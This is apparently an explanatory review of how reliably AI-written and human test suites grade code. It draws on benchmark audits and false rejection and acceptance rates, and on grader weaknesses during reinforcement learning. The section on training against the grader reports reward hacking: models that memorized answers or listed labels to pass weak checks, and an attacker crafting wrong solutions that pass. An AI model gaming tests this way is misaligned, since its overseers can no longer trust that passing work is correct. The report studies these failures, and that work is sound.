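A grader normally requires a solution to pass every test, so a validity rate of 96% is too low. Opus's suite for a typical application has roughly 600 tests. If 4% of them are wrong, about two dozen will fail on the reference implementation, and the grader will reject a correct program. Egashira and colleagues remove the invalid tests before they calculate the mutation score. Someone writing a grader from only a specification can't do that, because they have no correct program to run the tests on.

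The remaining tests may also reject correct programs. The prompt required each agent's suite to accept any implementation that follows the specification, but the benchmark checks the suite against only one. Egashira and colleagues acknowledge that the specifications and reference tests inherit bugs and incidental behaviour from the reference implementation. The validity rate can therefore reveal some false rejections, but it doesn't measure how often a suite would reject other people's correct programs.

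The specifications were also unusually good. When Egashira and colleagues replaced their own specification with the developers' documentation on 30 extensively documented applications, Sol's mutation score fell from 25.5% to 4.0%. Someone writing a grader from a short task description may face a similar problem.

#### Comparison with tests written from code

Pasternak and colleagues also tested two of the models, in a study where agents could read and run the code. Claude Opus 5 had a mutation score of 81.8% in that study and 55.5% on TestSuiteBench. GPT-5.6 Sol had 72.4% and 37.7%, respectively.

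Much of this gap probably comes from differences between the benchmarks. Egashira and colleagues refined their mutants to break as little as possible, and 73% of them fail exactly one reference test. Ordinary mutants are often much easier to catch; for example, a single assertion can catch all 11 replacements of a plus sign. The median application in TestSuiteBench also has about 7,000 lines of code, compared with 1,688 for the projects in the other study. The missing code may not explain much, since access to the working program barely changed Sol's mutation score, although reading source code could help in ways that running a program doesn't.

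The share of failing tests is easier to compare. When agents could run their tests, at most 0.2% of any agent's tests failed on the original code. On TestSuiteBench, 3.9% of Opus's tests and 5.6% of Sol's failed on the reference implementation.

The reference suites catch every mutant because Egashira and colleagues discarded any mutant that its intended test didn't catch. A coding agent had also written much of each suite, working from the project's tests and the program's behaviour. Opus's score of 55.5% therefore doesn't mean that it is worse than human testers.

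TestGenEval's original results come from older models, so a comparison with GPT-4o's 18.8% would say little about the difference between the tasks.

### Good regression tests that make bad graders

Tests by experienced developers can also be poor graders. SWE-bench grades solutions with tests that developers wrote to check their own bug fixes. SWE-bench Verified is a set of 500 SWE-bench problems, selected after three experts reviewed each candidate and those with unfair tests or unclear descriptions were removed.

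OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports an audit of 138 of these problems, which its model o3 had failed to solve consistently in 64 attempts. At least six software engineers reviewed each one. They found serious flaws in 59.4%:

- In 35.5% of the audited problems, the tests require implementation details that a correct solution doesn't need.
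- In 18.8%, they check for features that the description doesn't mention.
- The other 5.1% had various other flaws.

OpenAI chose problems that its model often failed, and unfair tests are one cause of failure, so the share of flawed problems in the whole benchmark is probably much lower. The about 82 flawed problems found so far are 16% of the benchmark's 500.

One of the problems requires a change to pylint, a tool that checks Python code. The developers' fix added a function called `get_annotation`, and their tests import it by name, but that name isn't in the bug report. A model that fixes the bug without creating a function with that name fails because the test file can't load.

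Another problem comes from a SymPy pull request that fixed three reported faults in one function. The description given to the model covers only one of them, but the tests check all three. Models often fixed the described fault but failed the tests for the other two.

Neither test would be a problem in whole-file test generation. `get_annotation` is already in the project, and a model that can see the SymPy function is free to test any of its behavior. TestGenEval takes its human-written suites from the same kind of pull request, so a suite that is a good example for that benchmark can still be unfair for grading unseen solutions.

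Over-specified tests can also favor models that have memorized the original project's code. The tests for one Django problem require an `edit_only` parameter that the description doesn't ask for, so a model that had never seen Django's later code would have to guess the name. While solving the problem, GPT-5.2 wrote that Django had introduced this parameter around version 4.1. The problem was one of 31 that GPT-5.2 solved even though OpenAI had judged them almost impossible.

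OpenAI at first recommended that developers switch to SWE-bench Pro, a newer benchmark with longer tasks. It withdrew that advice in July 2026 after a second audit, which it published as *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*. An automatic filter flagged 286 of the 731 public tasks. A researcher assisted by AI agents judged 200 of them broken (27.4% of the benchmark), and software engineers, five to a task, judged 249 broken (34.1%). OpenAI estimates that about 30% of the tasks are broken.

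This audit found that strict tests, missing requirements and misleading descriptions cause false rejections, while tests that check too little of the requested feature cause false acceptances. The engineers chose weak tests as the most common issue for 9.4% of the benchmark, and the agent-assisted review did so for 4.1%.

The best pass rate on SWE-bench Pro had meanwhile reached 80.3%. If 30% of the tasks are broken, only 70% are sound, so the best model must have passed at least a third of the broken ones. Weak tests, lucky guesses, and memorization could each explain some of these passes.

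OpenAI had some incentive to find fault with the tests, because its own models had failed many of these tasks. But outsiders can check examples such as the pylint one, and OpenAI also reported flaws that make scores too high. The detailed reviews covered only the tasks that the filter had flagged, so the 30% figure could be too low if the filter missed some broken tasks.

### Measuring both errors

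To calculate error rates, researchers need many solutions they already know to be correct or wrong. Programming contests are a good source because contest sites judge each submission with their own tests. The sites keep these tests secret, but the submissions and verdicts are often available.

CodeContests is a large training dataset built from such problems. Its creators made most of the tests automatically by altering existing ones. To measure how well these tests worked, Wang and colleagues ran them on 1.72 million submissions to 10,166 problems, with up to 100 correct and 100 wrong submissions per problem.

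On more than 4,000 problems, the tests rejected at least 90% of the correct submissions as well as at least 90% of the wrong ones, so these graders would have looked excellent to anyone who checked only the wrong submissions.

One of the two main causes Wang and colleagues found was that many tests used inputs the problem doesn't allow, for which a correct program may do anything. Only 67.1% of the 1.18 million tests they checked had valid inputs. *CodeHacker* (2026) gives a similar figure, 71.4%, for a sample of 2,000 problems.

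The other cause was problems with several right answers. If a program must order three jobs, and jobs A and B must both come before C, then A, B, C and B, A, C are both correct. A test that compares the output with only one of these orders will reject the other.

CodeContests+ replaces the old tests with new ones from two agents. One writes a program that generates inputs, and the other writes a program that checks whether the inputs follow the problem's rules. A third agent writes a checker, which decides whether an answer is correct instead of comparing it with a stored one. With these changes, about twice as many problems as before had tests that accepted at least 90% of correct submissions and rejected at least 90% of wrong ones.

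In *CodeContests-O*, Cai, Zhu and colleagues (2026) compared several datasets on about 11 million submissions. Their own method has GPT-5 write tests, run them on known solutions and revise them for up to three rounds. They also trained a small model, Qwen2.5-7B, on each dataset and measured the share of new contest problems it solved, which was about 25% before training.

| Dataset | Tests per problem | False rejection rate | False acceptance rate | Problems solved after training |
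|---|---|---|---|---|
| CodeContests | 96 | 14.8% | 18.5% | 27.1% |
| CodeContests+, smallest version | 25 | 14.3% | 14.0% | 26.5% |
| CodeContests+, largest version | 97 | 16.2% | 10.7% | 29.6% |
| HardTests | not reported | 31.9% | 10.8% | 26.5% |
| CodeContests-O | 40 | 10.6% | 9.1% | 34.6% |

Adding tests to CodeContests+ lowered false acceptance but slightly raised false rejection. *Reinforcement Learning for Code Optimization* (2026) explains why this tends to happen. A solution has to pass every test, so an extra test can only reduce the number of wrong solutions that get through. But it may reject correct ones, for instance because the test is too slow or breaks the problem's rules.

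HardTests, which focuses on difficult cases, has one of the lower false acceptance rates but rejects nearly a third of correct solutions. Training on it raised the model's score by only 1.5 points. This suggests that false rejection matters in training, but the datasets also differ in other ways, and the scores don't follow the error rates closely. The smallest version of CodeContests+ has lower error rates than CodeContests but produced a slightly worse model, though differences of about a point may be noise.

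The CodeContests-O result is somewhat inflated because its tests were revised using solutions that also appear in the evaluation. Before any revision, the tests had a false rejection rate of 14.0% and a false acceptance rate of 10.6%. Someone writing a grader for a new task would have no such solutions to learn from.

The two studies also differ widely on how often the original CodeContests rejects correct submissions. If the tests for more than 4,000 of 10,166 problems reject nearly all correct submissions, the average false rejection rate must be at least about 35%, far above the 14.8% in the table. One likely reason for the gap is that Cai and colleagues first discarded any supposedly correct submission that failed the problem's public examples. They may also have used checkers where Wang and colleagues compared outputs with stored answers. A grader's measured error rate depends a good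 deal on how researchers choose the solutions and compare the outputs, even with millions of labelled solutions.

Expert review can make the tests more accurate. *AetherCode* (2025) combined it with automatic test generation and reports that the resulting tests accepted no incorrect solutions and rejected no correct ones among those collected, though a new solution could still expose a gap.

### When a model trains against the grader

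Mutants stay the same however often a test suite misses them, but in reinforcement learning, each wrong solution the grader accepts makes the model more likely to produce similar ones. A grader that wrongly accepts 1% of solutions at the start of training may therefore wrongly accept a much larger share later.

These errors don't average out, because a weak test suite rewards the same wrong code every time the model submits it, as *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (2026) points out. The paper cites an audit of two public training benchmarks in which 25% to 28.5% of the tasks examined accepted at least one wrong solution. MBPP, a widely used set of short programming problems, has only about three tests per problem, so a program can pass without solving the general case.

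*Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of such errors, describes an experiment in which an attacker looked for wrong solutions that would pass the tests. The attacker succeeded on 18.4% of a sample of SWE-bench Verified tasks with one attempt, and on 28.5% with repeated attempts. Ordinary programmers don't try to fool the tests, so these figures are more relevant to training than to normal use.

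The review also describes models that researchers trained on logic puzzles. The models were supposed to find a general rule that explains a set of labelled examples, but the grader checked only whether the labels were right. Some models learned to list the labels one by one without finding a rule, and one did so on up to 74% of the hard puzzles. The wrong `shipping` program above is similar, since it stores the answers for a few weights instead of applying the formula.

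Adding tests to strengthen a weak grader can reintroduce false rejections. According to the same review, 61.9% of the extra tests that language models wrote to repair weak graders were defective and rejected the reference solution.

Some builders of training tasks now check for both errors before they use a grader. In *CodeMidas* (2026), a coding agent attempts each task four times, and a second agent reviews the attempts for correct solutions that failed and wrong ones that passed. The builders discard tasks if the second agent finds a defect in the tests. They also discard tasks that the coding agent always or never solves, partly because such results can indicate weak tests or missing requirements. This should remove many bad graders, but the second agent can make mistakes, and four attempts won't include every trick a model might discover over a long training run.

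### What carries over

Despite these differences, the two jobs share a lot of practical work. Both require getting unfamiliar code running, building valid objects and writing assertions that fail when the result is wrong. Boundary cases also matter in both.

*Two-Stage Reinforcement Learning for Sound and Adversarial Test Generation in Code LLMs* (2026) trains one model both to solve problems and to write tests for other solutions. It defines a good test as one that the reference solution passes and a wrong candidate fails. TestGenEval's mutation score rewards almost the same thing, with a mutant as the wrong candidate. The paper also argues that writing such tests improves a model's reasoning about unusual cases, which would help with both unit test generation and writing graders for unseen solutions.

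The evidence from agents fits this. Opus 5 did better than GPT-5.6 Sol both when they could read the code and when they had only a specification, though two models are too few to establish a pattern. The weaknesses are also similar. Tests that missed mutants on TestSuiteBench often covered the main feature but left out combinations of inputs and edge cases, much like the tests that models wrote for Java functions in the study by Shi and colleagues.

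Asserting exactly what the code returns raises TestGenEval scores, but it could make a grader reject correct solutions. A model that writes a grader from a reference implementation may copy details such as the wording of an error message or the order of a list. These tests will all pass on the reference implementation, so running them there won't reveal the problem.

A high TestGenEval score, especially a high mutation score, is reasonable evidence that a model can build working tests and choose inputs that expose small mistakes. Those skills help a grader avoid accepting incorrect solutions, at least those not written to fool it. The score is weak evidence that the model can work out correct behaviour from a description, and it doesn't measure whether the model's tests would accept a correct solution written differently. To measure that, a benchmark would have to run each test suite on several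 correct programs written by different people.
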